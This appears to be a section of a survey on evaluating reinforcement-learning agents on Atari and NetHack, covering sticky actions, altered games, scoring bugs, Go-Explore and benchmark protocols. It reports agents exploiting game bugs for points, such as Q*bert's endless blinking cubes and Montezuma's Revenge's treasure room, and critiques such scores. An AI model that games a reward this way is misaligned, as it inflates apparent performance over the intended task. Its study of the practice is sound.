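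*Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used 25% stickiness in some experiments and none in others. For runs without stickiness, its list of settings describes the Pong opponent and the Breakout ball as "reactive". This is a poor substitute for randomness, if it is meant as one, because a ball that reacts to the paddle still reacts the same way to the same moves. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) also mixes the two settings.

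A study can have good reason to leave sticky actions off. *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (2026) tested DIAMOND, a neural network that predicts the next frame of a game from recent frames and actions. The paper turned sticky actions off because DIAMOND had trained without them. These papers are too few to show how common each setting is, but readers cannot assume that a recent Atari score was measured with sticky actions.

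### Does stickiness change the game?

Sticky actions change the original game, because the Atari console always responded to the joystick. Hausknecht and Stone, who favoured random repeats, conceded that any randomness added from outside must lower a learning agent's performance. They thought two-player games might eventually be a better solution, because the opponent would supply the variation.

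The objection has some merit in games that reward perfect timing. With sticky actions, even an ideal player will sometimes move a frame late, so the highest possible score may be lower. Sarsa(λ)'s losses also suggest that the rule does not fully meet its second aim. Scores with and without sticky actions should not appear in the same ranking.

The objection is a weak reason to prefer the deterministic version, though, because play at home never repeated itself exactly either. Sticky actions restore some of that variation with an average delay of only a third of a frame, and they hardly lowered DQN's scores.

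### Agents that watch the wrong thing

A more serious limitation is that sticky actions vary only the timing of the agent's moves. The colours, layout and opponents' behaviour stay the same, so an agent can respond to the screen, cope with every delay and still rely on a pattern that has little to do with playing well.

In Pong, for example, the computer opponent moves its paddle towards the height of the ball, so the paddle's position is a good clue to the ball's. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) tested whether agents depended on that clue. The researchers had no source code for the games, so they overwrote values in the console's memory while a game was running. In their altered Pong, the opponent stands still after returning the ball until the agent hits it back. The ball behaves as before.

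They trained agents with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, for 10 million frames and averaged the results over three training runs. They also had at least three people play each game. Some of their results were:

| Game and change | PPO, original game | PPO, altered game | PPO trained on the altered game | People, original game | People, altered game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
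| Pong, opponent waits | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Freeway, cars all one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Freeway, cars all one speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 | 726 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |

In Pong, the agent went from winning easily to losing badly. An agent trained on the altered version won easily, so the altered game is not too hard to learn, and the original agent must have relied heavily on the opponent's paddle. Delfosse and colleagues add that a common diagnostic tool, which highlights the parts of the screen that influence a network, would not have revealed this reliance. It highlights the ball and both paddles, so the agent appears to be following the ball.

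The Kangaroo result is weaker evidence. The agent scored zero once its enemies were gone, but so did an agent trained without enemies. Both may have failed to find the long route to the goal without smaller rewards along the way. The human results come from very few players, and people were poor at Pong even before it was altered. In the altered game, the agent judged to have failed played about as well as they did.

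*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, by Blüml, Delfosse and colleagues, is the larger follow-up, and it tested five standard kinds of agent, including DQN and PPO, on altered versions of 17 games. It is directly relevant to sticky actions because its agents trained with a stickiness of 0.25. Most of the agents came from other researchers' published collections, and they had trained for the usual 200 million frames. Most changes to the games made them easier or should have made no difference. For example, one change stops all the cars in Freeway, and another moves the shields in Space Invaders one or three pixels to the right.

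Every kind of agent did worse on average. IMPALA, which trains on experience from many copies of a game at once and uses a more complex network than the others, was the most robust of the five. Its average stayed above the human reference, but it lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games that Blüml and colleagues also tested on people. The scores of the roughly 130 people in that study rose in 13 of the 15 games and fell in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars that chase the player, and in Ms. Pac-Man, where it rearranged the maze.

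The comparison with people is slightly uneven. The participants were beginners who had practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for another 15 during the first test. They were probably still improving when they reached the altered version, and they had 15 minutes to get used to it. The agents could not learn during their tests. These differences may exaggerate the gap between people and agents, but they cannot explain why agents got worse when the game became easier.

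Agents trained with sticky actions still failed when the game changed in ways that a person would barely notice. Altered games can reveal this dependence on small details, but Blüml and colleagues acknowledge that if the benchmark becomes popular, researchers may end up fitting their agents to its particular changes.

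## Q*bert and other bugs that raise or lower scores

Random starts, sticky actions and altered games test how an agent copes with change. They offer little protection when a game awards points by mistake or fails to record points an agent has earned. In the best-known case, from 2018, a bug in Q\*bert gave an agent nearly a million points.

### Blinking cubes

In Q\*bert, the player changes a cube's colour by landing on it and completes the level by changing every cube. Enemies chase the player, including a snake called Coily. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) trained agents on Q\*bert and seven other Atari games with an *evolution strategy*, which improves a neural network by random variation and selection. The paper tested whether a very simple version from the 1970s could match a specialised one that OpenAI had published in 2017.

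The method starts with a network of about 1.7 million random parameters. In each round it makes 798 copies, adds different random noise to each, and has every copy play one episode. It then ranks the copies by score and shifts the network towards the best 50:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sigma \sum_{j=1}^{50} w_j\,\epsilon_j$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the network's parameters in round $t$, $\epsilon_j$ is the noise in the copy that ranked $j$-th, $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise, and $w_j$ is a weight that shrinks as $j$ increases. The best copy gets about 8% of the total weight and the fiftieth gets almost none. Copies are ranked only by their total score in an episode, so a copy that finds a bug by chance ranks first, and the next network moves slightly toward it.

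One of the resulting agents completes the first level of Q\*bert and then hops from cube to cube, apparently at random. The game does not advance to the second level. The cubes blink, and the score climbs to nearly a million before the episode reaches its limit of 25,000 steps. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why this happened.

### How eight episodes made the average

They trained each method three times and tested each final network over 30 episodes. For the longer of their two training times, the table gives the mean score in Q\*bert and the standard deviation across those episodes.

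| Training run | Simple evolution strategy | OpenAI's strategy, rebuilt by Chrabaszcz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 263,242 ± 433,050 | 12,775 ± 0 |
| Middle | 16,673 ± 6 | 5,075 ± 0 |
| Worst | 5,137 ± 4,094 | 4,300 ± 0 |

The agent that found the bug could not trigger it reliably, and 22 of its 30 episodes ended with a low score. Chrabaszcz and colleagues do not list the individual scores, but two round numbers reproduce their result almost exactly. Suppose the eight good episodes earned 969,000 points each and the 22 others earned 6,600 each:

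$$\frac{8 \times 969{,}000 + 22 \times 6{,}600}{30} = \frac{7{,}752{,}000 + 145{,}200}{30} = 263{,}240$$

The standard deviation of these 30 scores is about 432,900, which also fits. On these figures, eight episodes account for 98% of the points, and no episode scored close to the mean of 263,242. The median would be 6,600, about half of what the best network from OpenAI's strategy scored every time, although the simple strategy's mean is 20 times as high.

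Every test episode began with up to 30 random no-ops. Each network with a zero in the right-hand column still got the same score in all 30 episodes, so the no-ops added little variation. For the agent that found the bug, they made the exploit unreliable but did not prevent it, since the same network triggered the bug from some starts and missed it from others.

Sticky actions would probably make the bug work even less often, but it could still distort the mean score. If it worked in only one episode out of 100, it would add about 9,600 points to the mean, more than the agent earned in a typical episode without it.

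### A fault in the cartridge

In an AtariAge forum thread opened by mckafka99 (2018), a player called gsampson35 reported triggering the bug on a real console, although some Atari players had suspected that the emulator caused it. The bug appears when a player follows the agent's route, pauses for a split second when the level ends, and then moves around the bottom two rows. Another player had triggered it by accident while tugging at the joystick during the end-of-level bonus, but he could never repeat it consistently and didn't notice that it gave extra points.

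In 2020, the user ChildOfCv proposed a cause in a second thread, opened by LS650 (2018). When a level ends, the game counts down a bonus. It stores this countdown in memory directly after a list of horizontal positions for objects on the pyramid's rows. Another bug sometimes makes Coily move two squares at once. If that takes him one row below the pyramid, the game writes his position over the countdown, which then never reaches zero, so the bonus never stops. ChildOfCv called this "just a theory" and had not checked it against the memory of a running game, but it explains why the level never ends and why Coily disappears from the screen.

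The evolution strategy also found another way to score in Q\*bert, and press coverage tended to mention the two methods together. The agent waits until Coily is right beside it and jumps off the pyramid. Coily follows and dies. The agent loses a life, but the points for killing Coily are enough to earn a new one, so it can keep repeating the cycle. AtariAge users already knew they could lure Coily off the top cube for unlimited points. This is legal play, because the game is meant to award points when Coily falls, even if its designers would have preferred the player to finish the level.

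### Bugs that hide skill

Other bugs make a good agent look worse. In Asterix, Video Pinball and Defender, the score counter rolls over to zero at one million, which gives the agent a reward of about minus one million. When Toromanoff and colleagues trained Rainbow on Asterix, its scores rose to a million and then fell to seemingly random values between zero and a million, even though the agent was playing almost perfectly.

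An agent that earns 900,000 points keeps them all, while one that earns 2,100,000 crosses the one-million limit twice and ends up with 100,000. Averaging doesn't correct this. If a strong agent's final scores are spread evenly between zero and a million, its mean will be about 500,000, well below the weaker agent's 900,000. Toromanoff and colleagues saw the same pattern in the published Asterix scores of Rainbow and of Ape-X, a system that trains on many copies of a game at once.

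DQN and many of its successors train on *clipped* rewards, which means that the training code limits every reward to between −1 and 1. Losing a million points in a rollover then counts the same as losing one point, so training may do little to discourage it.

BattleZone and Yar's Revenge have a different fault, which Toromanoff and colleagues attribute to the emulator. An episode can hang, so that nothing the agent does earns points or ends the game. They left one hung episode running with random actions for more than 20 hours and nothing happened. The hang occurs consistently in BattleZone and less often in Yar's Revenge, and a single unhandled case can ruin a training run. The usual 30-minute cap hides the problem by cutting the episode off, so they found it only by chance, after removing the cap. They now end any episode that goes five minutes without a reward, and they think other games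 may hang too.

An agent can also get stuck without any bug. In Breakout, nothing happens until the player presses Fire, and an agent that has not learned this can wait a long time. Toromanoff and colleagues rightly count this as part of the game, since a general agent should learn which button starts it.

### NetHack under a full moon

NetHack is a 1987 dungeon-exploration game that generates a new dungeon for every playthrough. In 2024, the AI researcher Bartłomiej Cupiał reported that a trained agent's score had suddenly dropped by about 40% from its usual 5,000 or so points. By comparison, the winner of a 2021 competition had a median score of 5,300, according to *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (2022). Cupiał traced the drop to the date, because there was a full moon that day and NetHack plays differently during one. His account is informal, so the 40% figure is less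 reliable than one from a controlled test, but the full moon's effect on the game is well documented.

NetHack reads the date and time from the computer's clock. According to the NetHack Wiki's *Time* page, a full moon raises the player's Luck by one and makes werecreatures more likely to appear as animals. Friday the 13th lowers Luck by one, and undead monsters do double damage between midnight and 1 a.m. NetHack checks the date only when a player starts or restores a game. It divides the lunar month into eight phases, so roughly one day in eight counts as a full moon.

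Extra Luck should help the player, so a 40% drop is surprising. A full moon also changes how some monsters behave and puts a message on the screen ("You are lucky! Full moon tonight."). The agent may have played worse because it had rarely or never seen these changes in training. If so, the low score reflects a real weakness in the agent, but one that has little to do with how well it plays on other days.

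Running more episodes on the same day does not remove this effect. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which introduced the standard software for training agents on the game, calls for an average over 1,000 episodes with unseen random seeds. This averages out random differences between dungeons, but if all 1,000 episodes start under a full moon, they all share its effects. Two teams could therefore follow the protocol on different days and test their agents under different conditions.

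Tests of language models have a similar problem. Many send the model the current date in its *system prompt*, the instructions that come before the user's question. *Dating the Model* (2026) varied only this date and found accuracy differences of up to 6% on questions whose answers do not depend on time, enough to change the ranking of some models. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) audited eleven widely used evaluation tools and leaderboards and found that none held the date constant by default.

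Controlling the clock fixes this problem. *ProgramDistill* (2026), which builds programming tasks from web applications, records the time of each session and sets the application's clock back to that time for every replay. The clock then runs at normal speed, so delays and time limits still work. A NetHack test could do the same, or run on several chosen dates and report each one.

### Should an exploit count?

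The argument for counting the Q\*bert score is that the agent did what the researchers asked, which was to score points. It used the same screen and joystick actions as any other agent, and the bug was in the original game, where a person could have exploited it too. Finding a bug also takes search, and Chrabaszcz and colleagues list the discovery among their contributions as evidence of what a simple evolution strategy can do.

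*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) defends the scientific value of such results more broadly. It collects 32 anecdotes about evolutionary algorithms that surprised their makers, and its many co-authors include Chrabaszcz and Hutter. Lehman et al. complain that researchers usually fix the bug and move on, so the field never hears about it. The paper separates badly specified goals from "unintended debugging", in which evolution finds a fault that nobody knew about. Luring Coily to his death fits the description of a badly specified goal, since the score rewards something other than finishing levels, while the blinking cubes count as unintended debugging.

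A result can be worth publishing and still not belong in a table that compares how well agents play. The BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* quotes Warren Davis, who worked on the arcade version of Q\*bert, as saying of the blinking cubes that "this certainly doesn't look right". The points came from a countdown that failed to stop, and the agent's apparently random hopping meanwhile had nothing to do with avoiding enemies or planning a route. The exploit is also weak evidence of good search, because the agent found it in only one of the three training runs.

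Finding bugs in a game is a different skill from playing it well. In *Using Genius AI Models for Important Things*, Thacker (2026) describes having an AI model look for a way to crash NetHack 5 on demand. The model found one within a few hours, and Thacker used it to cheat at the game. Finding the bug took considerable ability, but it is very little evidence of whether the model could survive in the dungeon.

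People who keep game records also have to decide which bugs to allow. TASVideos publishes playthroughs that people construct frame by frame on an emulator. In *Submission #7064*, Lobsterzelda describes a Seaquest "glitch" caused by an error in an old version of the emulator, which let the player's ship move a few pixels further into an enemy submarine than it could on a real Atari. He says the earlier run should have been kept off the site for this reason. The Q\*bert exploit would be allowed under that standard because it works on the console. The standard makes sense for a contest to get the best possible result in a particular game, but a benchmark is supposed to measure something more general.

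When comparing playing skill, it is better to leave points from a known bug out of the main score and report them separately. Researchers should set this rule before they see the results and apply it to every agent. Otherwise, they could use it to discard a rival's inconvenient score. The rule would exclude points from the blinking cubes but keep those from Coily's fall and DQN's tunnel in Breakout.

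### Catching bugs before they reach the table

Watching the agent play is the simplest check, but the choice of episodes matters. Someone who picked three of the 30 Q\*bert episodes at random would have had a 38% chance of missing the bug. Watching the highest-scoring episode would have revealed it, and watching the lowest-scoring one can expose a hang or a rollover.

It can also expose legal behaviour that the average score hides. In Bank Heist, Toromanoff and colleagues found an agent that kept collecting the same reappearing bonus until time ran out, which earned points steadily but led to a poor final score. The organisers of the 2021 NetHack competition studied the finalists' episodes and found that some agents ended an episode once they had reached a certain score, or stayed near the top of the dungeon. NetHack's score is an imperfect guide to progress, and experts can win the game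 while keeping their score low, so *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) also reports a separate measure of progress through the game.

A median next to the mean, or a plot of all 30 scores, would have shown without any video that the agent had two very different kinds of Q\*bert episode. *Katakomba* (2023), a set of tools for NetHack research, likewise argues that an average alone is unreliable when scores vary as widely as they do in NetHack, and recommends also reporting the dungeon level on which the agent died.

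Software can check for impossible rewards. Toromanoff and colleagues found no legitimate reward below −1,000 in any of their 61 games, so they advise treating anything lower as a probable rollover and ignoring it. This check would miss the Q\*bert bug, whose points are positive and need not arrive in large amounts. A gain of 969,000 points over 25,000 steps averages only about 39 per step. To catch such bugs, the software would also have to flag long stretches in which the score keeps rising but the game never reaches the next level.

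## Montezuma's Revenge: may an agent train in a repeatable world?

In November 2018, a team at Uber AI Labs announced that it had solved Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which most learning agents never got past the first room. Its algorithm, Go-Explore, first searched for a solution in a deterministic copy of the game, jumping back to earlier moments whenever that helped. It trained a network to cope with randomness only after this search. Researchers had debated how much randomness a test should contain, but few had asked whether training also needs it.

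### Five obstacles before the first point

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides an explorer through underground chambers, collecting keys and jewels and avoiding traps. The first reward is a key in the opening room. To reach it, the explorer has to go down a ladder, down a rope, down a second ladder, over a skull and up a third ladder. An agent that learns by trial and error gets no reward to learn from until it completes all five steps in a row. If each step had a 10% chance of success, one attempt in 100,000 would reach the key. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) reports that random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps.

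Longer training does little to help. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) lists standard agents that scored 2,500 points or less with up to 22 billion frames of experience. Pitfall, the other game in the paper, is harder. It has only 32 treasures in 255 rooms, and many actions lose points, so agents learn to stand still or pace near the start.

The game becomes much easier for an agent that can return to earlier moments, which an emulator allows by saving and reloading the complete state of the console. Salimans and Chen explain the benefit with a toy problem, in which an agent walks along a cliff path of $N$ steps. At each step, one action moves it forward and the other sends it over the edge and back to the start, and the only reward is at the far end. A random walker needs about $2^N$ tries, or roughly a million for 20 steps. If the agent can start one step from the end,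 it needs only one correct action. Once it has learned that action, it starts two steps from the end, and continues moving back in this way. The training time then grows with $N^2$, which is 400 for 20 steps.

### Learning backwards from one recorded game

Salimans and Chen applied this idea to Montezuma's Revenge. They recorded themselves playing one game, with a tool that let them rewind after mistakes, and scored 71,500 points in about 15 minutes. Their agent began training near the end of the recording. When at least 20% of its attempts matched or beat the recording's score from that point on, the training program moved the starting point a little earlier. After two weeks of training on 128 GPUs, the agent played the whole game without the recording.

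The trained agent scored 74,500 points, more than any earlier published result. With a stickiness of 25%, its average fell to 10,000. Starting with up to 30 random no-ops hardly affected it, and most of those episodes still reached at least 71,500. Testing it only with no-op starts would not have revealed how fragile it was. Salimans and Chen remark, without measurements, that human players also do worse when their actions stick, though by less.

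The agent also discovered, to its makers' surprise, that a key it had already collected reappeared, which let it take a different route from the one in the recording. The code's documentation, OpenAI's *Learn RL policies on Atari by resetting from a demonstration* (2018), attributes this to "a flaw in the emulator", but Salimans and Chen's December 2018 paper calls it "a feature of the game", saying the key returns after enough time. The paper is the later source and the only one that gives a mechanism, so the emulator was probably not at fault. If so, the agent earned its points legitimately, and this case does not belong with the blinking cubes of Q\*bert.

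The training method is expensive and unreliable. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration*, the July 2018 announcement of the result, acknowledges that some training runs failed. The 74,500 points came from one successful run, which the researchers could not afford to repeat. The method also needs somebody to supply a good recording.

### How Go-Explore finds its own recordings

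Go-Explore replaces the human recording with a search. It keeps an archive of *cells*, each representing a group of similar game states. In the simplest version, the program shrinks each screen to an 11-by-8-pixel greyscale image with eight brightness levels, and screens that produce the same image belong to the same cell. For each cell, the archive stores the best known route from the start of the game, that route's score and length, and a saved emulator state.

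The search repeats four steps:

1. Choose a cell, with a preference for promising ones, such as those it has rarely visited.
2. Load the saved state for that cell.
3. Take up to 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time.
4. Add any new cells to the archive, and replace the stored route to an old cell if the new one scores more, or scores the same in fewer moves.

This phase uses no neural network. Its output is a fixed list of moves, like the Brute's. The Brute treats two routes to the same screen as unrelated, while Go-Explore puts them in one cell and keeps the better one. Because the game is deterministic, the agent could also return to a cell by replaying the stored moves, but loading the saved state is faster. Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018) report in the Uber announcement, *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*,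 that loading saved states let them solve the first level 45 times faster.

Ecoffet and colleagues designed the archive to fix two weaknesses of the usual approach, which gives the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The bonus runs out as states become familiar, so an agent that explores half of one maze and then wanders into another may have no incentive to return to the first. The agent also keeps taking random actions on its way to a distant state. If a route needs 500 exact actions and each has a 1% chance of being replaced by a random one, the agent completes the route without a random action less than 1% of the time.

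A second version of Go-Explore uses knowledge of the game. It defines each cell by the explorer's position, the room, the level and the keys he holds, which hand-written code extracts from the screen. This knowledge reduced the average number of frames the search needed to solve the first level from 640 million, counting only the runs that succeeded, to 58 million.

The second phase, which Ecoffet and colleagues call *robustification*, turns the lists of moves into a closed-loop policy. It uses Salimans and Chen's method, with recordings from the search in place of a human one, and adds randomness to the game during training. Only 40% of attempts with a single recording succeeded, but all five attempts with ten recordings per network did. The final network takes only the screen as input, even if the search used game knowledge.

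### The scores, by date

The Uber team first tested its networks with random no-ops alone and added sticky actions after other researchers complained. The table gives average scores, and every row except the last is for networks from the second phase.

| Date and conditions | Montezuma's Revenge, no game knowledge | Montezuma's Revenge, game knowledge | Pitfall, game knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
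| 26 November 2018: no-op starts | 35,410 | 469,209 | over 21,000 |
| 3 December 2018: same networks, sticky actions at test | 19,540 | 72,543 | 4,655 |
| 12 December 2018: sticky actions in the second phase and at test | 33,836 | 281,264 | 20,527 |
| January 2019: no-op starts and sticky actions in the second phase and at test | 43,763 | 666,474 | 59,494 |
| January 2019: search phase only, no randomness | 57,439 | 148,220 | 70,264 |

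Sticky actions cut the November scores in Montezuma's Revenge by 45% without game knowledge and by 85% with it. The original networks had therefore relied heavily on exact timing. Training with sticky actions recovered nearly all of the loss without game knowledge and part of the loss with it, so this weakness came from how the team had trained the networks and did not show that the approach was unsound. For comparison, the best earlier average score without human demonstrations was 11,347, and human experts averaged 34,900.

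With game knowledge, the final networks scored 666,474 on average, far more than the search that produced their recordings. The recordings covered only the first three levels, but later levels are nearly identical to the third, and the networks solved 49.7 levels on average. A memorised list of moves could not get past the recorded levels, least of all with sticky actions, so these networks must respond to the screen. The average score is imprecise, since it comes from five training runs and has a 95% confidence interval of 461,016 to 915,557.

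Ecoffet and colleagues also report a record of 18,003,200 points, far above the human world record of 1,219,200. The score comes from their best single run, which lasted the equivalent of 28.7 hours of play after they removed the usual episode cap of 400,000 frames, or just under two hours. It is fair to compare this score with a human record that had no time limit, but not with other agents' average scores.

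Pitfall shows how much the method can depend on game knowledge. Without it, the search visited about 22 rooms and found no treasure, because many rooms look alike and become identical when the screen image is shrunk. Adding game knowledge let the search visit all 255 rooms. The second phase then failed on the full-length recordings and worked only after the researchers shortened them. They suspect the look-alike rooms caused this failure too, since the network has to tell rooms apart from the screen.

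### The treasure room

The search also found a bug. Each level of Montezuma's Revenge ends in a treasure room, where the player collects gems for a limited time before moving to the next level. A particular sequence of actions stops the game from advancing. Gems worth 1,000 points then keep appearing, and the agent can collect them indefinitely.

Without game knowledge, 57 of 100 searches solved the first level, and in 51 of those 57 the highest-scoring route used this bug. Ecoffet and colleagues removed these routes before the second phase and used the best remaining one from each search. Otherwise, the second phase would have been filled with recordings of an explorer who never leaves the treasure room. The search-phase average of 57,439 appears to include points from the bug, so the drop to 43,763 in the final networks does not measure how much randomness lowered the score. Searches with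 game knowledge used the bug less because they gave priority to cells in the highest level they had reached.

### Were the rivals playing the same game?

The day after the announcement, the machine learning researcher Alex Irpan (2018) published a critique on his blog. He objected, among other things, that Go-Explore had been tested only with no-ops, while its leading rival had been tested with sticky actions. He thought retraining the networks would easily fix this, and the Uber team did so within about two weeks. Lehman and colleagues said they had not known of the shift towards sticky actions. Go-Explore's lead shrank but remained large, so this objection no longer counts against the result.

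Irpan cared more about how the agent had trained. Go-Explore's rival was RND, the method from *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), which rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar screens. RND had coped with randomness throughout training and never loaded a saved state, while Go-Explore loaded saved states in both phases. Irpan pointed to experiments on simulated robots in which starting from a wider range of states helped more than almost any change of algorithm. Some of Go-Explore's advantage could therefore come from its access to the emulator, and the published comparison does not show how much.

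Emulator access alone was clearly not enough. Ecoffet and colleagues note that UCT, a well-known planning algorithm, scores zero in Montezuma's Revenge even when it can plan directly in the emulator, so the archive must contribute something. But we can't infer from UCT's failure how RND would have done with saved states, and nobody in this dispute ran that experiment.

Other critics doubted the approach would be useful elsewhere. The Register's *Montezuma's Revenge can finally be laid to rest* (2018) quotes Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games, as saying Go-Explore "throws the whole RL problem overboard" and simply searches. He thought it might suit warehouse robots, as long as the warehouse layout stayed the same. Rupam Mahmood, who led research at a robotics company, said differences between simulators and the real world had made it hard for existing methods to learn on physical robots.

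Lehman and colleagues replied that engineers who want a reliable robot have no reason to care whether its training was deterministic, as long as it works when conditions vary. Learning directly on a robot is slow and can damage it, so most applications would train in a simulator anyway, and nearly any simulator can be made deterministic. They accepted that some agents have to learn in the real world, where nobody can restore an earlier state, so they proposed two versions of the benchmark, one with randomness only at test time and one with randomness in training as well. They claimed the record only for the first and acknowledged that RND held it for the second.

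### When a perfect plan fails in the wind

The reply assumes that the second phase can repair whatever the search finds. Irpan's counterexample is an archery range with two targets. One has a tiny bullseye worth 100 points and the other a wide one worth 50. Without wind, a search will always choose the tiny bullseye. Suppose that in gusty wind the archer hits the tiny bullseye 10% of the time and the wide one 80%. Shots at the tiny bullseye then average 10 points and shots at the wide one 40, but the search has recorded only shots at the tiny one.

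Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the same danger with a busy highway. In a deterministic world, the agent can learn exactly when to run between the cars, and the archive will keep this route instead of the longer one over a bridge. If the traffic varies, no training in the second phase can make the run safe. They suggest giving the second phase more routes to learn from, including some that use the bridge, but they did not know how common such problems are. The high scores with sticky actions show that the second phase worked in Montezuma's Revenge, but they are weak evidence about tasks with more randomness.

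Irpan also argued that the answer depends on what a benchmark is for. People accept almost any method that plays superhuman chess, because that was the goal. Researchers use Montezuma's Revenge to compare learning methods, so they withhold information that would make it easy. He recalled a 2017 system for Ms. Pac-Man that saved its moves whenever it completed a level and replayed them the next time it reached that level. It scored a million points with this trick and about 25,000 without it.

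Toromanoff and colleagues, whose SABER benchmark standardises Atari testing, sided with the critics in 2019. They require the same conditions in training and testing because this is "more in line with realistic tasks". That reason is debatable, since many real robots learn in simulators. A better reason is that the rule makes scores comparable. If only one of two methods may restore saved states, the difference between their scores reflects both the methods themselves and the ability to restore states.

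The Uber team's argument shows that its final networks are good players, regardless of how they were trained, because they earned their scores playing from the screen under sticky actions. Most readers of an Atari table would also take those scores to mean that Go-Explore is a better learning method than RND, which the argument doesn't establish. The proposal for two benchmarks is therefore sensible, but it works only if researchers state which version they used next to every score.

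*First return, then explore*, an updated paper by Ecoffet and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2021, adds a version of Go-Explore that allows randomness throughout training. Instead of loading a saved state, it trains a network to travel back to a chosen cell. Irpan had predicted that sticky actions at every stage would lead to qualitatively different algorithms. The new version kept the archive but had to replace state loading, which depended on determinism, with a learned skill.

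### Exploration bonuses under one set of rules

The bonus methods that Go-Explore overtook had never been compared fairly with one another. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) found that published agents differed in their learning algorithms, training length, use of sticky actions and resets, and the games used to test them. They added each of several bonuses to the same Rainbow agent, trained every version for 200 million frames with sticky actions, and averaged five runs on Montezuma's Revenge.

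At each step, the agent trains on a combined reward:

$$r_t = e_t + \beta\, i_t$$

Here $e_t$ is the reward from the game, $i_t$ is the bonus and $\beta$ sets how much the bonus counts. The methods differ in how they compute $i_t$. *Pseudo-counts*, which date from 2016, estimate how often the agent has seen a state and give a bonus of one divided by the square root of that estimate, so a state seen 100 times gets a tenth of the bonus for a state seen once. RND trains one network to predict the output of another whose weights are random and fixed. The bonus is the prediction error, which is large on unfamiliar screens. A third method, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, rewards the agent when it fails to predict the consequences of its own actions.

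The comparison also included *ε-greedy* exploration, which has no bonus and occasionally takes a random action. It did badly on Montezuma's Revenge, while the bonus methods consistently reached 2,500 points and often more. One of the pseudo-count methods reached about 5,000, matching the newer bonuses. Having some bonus therefore still helped in this game, but the newer bonuses no longer appeared better than the older ones.

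Taïga and colleagues also report that methods first built on versions of DQN scored higher with Rainbow than in their original papers, mostly because Rainbow is the stronger agent. A new exploration bonus tested on a new agent could seem to improve exploration when much of the gain came from the agent.

The benefit mostly disappeared in other games. In five of six games classed as hard to explore, the bonuses did about as well as ε-greedy, and in Gravitar ε-greedy clearly beat them. In the five games that the ALE's creators had set aside for tuning, pseudo-counts did worse than ε-greedy in all but Seaquest, and the two newer bonuses only matched ε-greedy. Following common practice, the researchers had tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, which could have put the bonuses at a disadvantage in other games.

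*On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021), the full version of the study, addressed that possibility. It covered the whole Atari suite and reached the same conclusions after tuning the bonuses for easy games. Training for a billion frames instead of 200 million did not help any of the methods on the hard games.

In the 2019 comparison, RND scored well below its published 11,347, but this does not refute the earlier result, because Taïga and colleagues tested only RND's bonus and left out other techniques from the original paper that had been critical to its performance. They argue that those techniques might have helped the other bonuses too, but they did not test this. Their experiment isolates the bonus from the rest of the system, so it cannot show which complete agent is best at Montezuma's Revenge.

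Later work found that the amount of randomness also affects the ranking. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced CFN, another method based on estimated counts. In the default version of Montezuma's Revenge, CFN, RND and an older pseudo-count method performed similarly, and all comfortably beat plain Rainbow. When the researchers made the actions stickier, CFN pulled ahead of RND. They had expected this because they thought bonuses based on prediction error suit unpredictable environments less well than counts do.

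## Rainbow re-scored under one protocol

Taïga and colleagues could compare exploration bonuses fairly because they reran all of them. In the same year, Toromanoff and colleagues retrained the well-known Rainbow agent under stricter conditions than its creators had used and compared the new scores with the published ones. Rainbow's median score fell by more than a third. The drop was nearly as large as the gap between Rainbow and DQN, although Rainbow adds six improvements to DQN.

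### Four settings and which way they push

The table lists the conditions of the published Rainbow results, the re-run, and SABER, the standard that Toromanoff and colleagues then proposed. The last column gives the current ALE defaults, as listed by Castro.

| Setting | Rainbow as published | Rainbow re-run | SABER | ALE defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stickiness | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A training episode ends when | the agent loses a life | the game is over | the game is over | depends on the library |
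| Actions on offer | only those the game uses | all 18 | all 18 | only those the game uses |
| Episode cap | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | none (100 hours in practice) | 30 minutes |

A longer episode cap usually raises scores, but the increase varies widely between games. In Atlantis and Enduro, a good agent never dies, so its score grows steadily with the time allowed and is about six times as high after 30 minutes as after five. Machado and colleagues used a five-minute cap in their 2017 benchmark, while the published Rainbow results used 30 minutes. Comparing Atlantis scores from the two could therefore make one of two equally good agents look six times better.

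A time cap can also hide real differences between algorithms. Ape-X, Rainbow and IQN have almost the same published scores in Atlantis and Video Pinball because all three survive until time runs out, so the small remaining differences are weak evidence about how the algorithms compare.

The best published Atlantis score was 2,311,815, from the paper that introduced PPO. Toromanoff and colleagues call it "almost certainly wrong", because it seems impossible to earn that many points in 30 minutes. The agent probably played for longer. The paper that introduced C51 contained the same kind of mistake and was later corrected.

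The cap even changes what counts as good play. Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022) point out in *Atari-5* that a short cap in the shooting game Demon Attack rewards an agent for taking risks to score quickly, while a long one rewards it for staying alive.

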